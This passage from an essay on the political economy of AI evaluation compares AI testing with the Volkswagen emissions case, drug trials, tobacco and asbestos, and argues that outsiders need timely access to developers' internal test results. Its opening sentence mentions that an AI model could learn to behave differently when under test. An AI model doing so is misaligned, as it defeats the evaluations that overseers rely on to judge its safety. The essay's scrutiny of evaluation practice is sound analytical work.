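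Volkswagen's engineers cheated on purpose, but an AI model could learn to behave differently under test without anyone at the company intending it, and most weaknesses in capability tests can arise without cheating. Drug trials are a better guide to those weaknesses because a sponsor can miss a harm through a small sample, a vague question or a short follow-up. Vioxx is a poor example of this because the dispute was mainly about what Merck did with data it already had.

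The tobacco industry is a better precedent for influence over a whole field of research. McCaslin and colleagues point to its flawed studies and its selective funding of sympathetic scientists. AI developers have a similar opportunity, because they control access to unreleased models and can choose which outside groups to work with. But *The AI Eval Political Economy* notes that many prominent testing organisations share funders with groups that campaign for AI safety policy. Those funders have no obvious reason to prefer reassuring results, so outside research on AI may be biased in either direction. Unlike cigarette makers, AI developers have also announced that their own latest products had reached a critical level of danger.

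The energy and asbestos industries promoted their products as harmless even though their own research contradicted this. These cases are most relevant to what developers know about their unreleased models and about how much AI is speeding up their own work. METR could judge Anthropic's account of that speed-up only because the company shared internal data with it. Internal asbestos documents were still useful decades later because people were still falling ill from the same material. An AI developer's internal test results may concern a model the company has already replaced, so outsiders need to see them within weeks.
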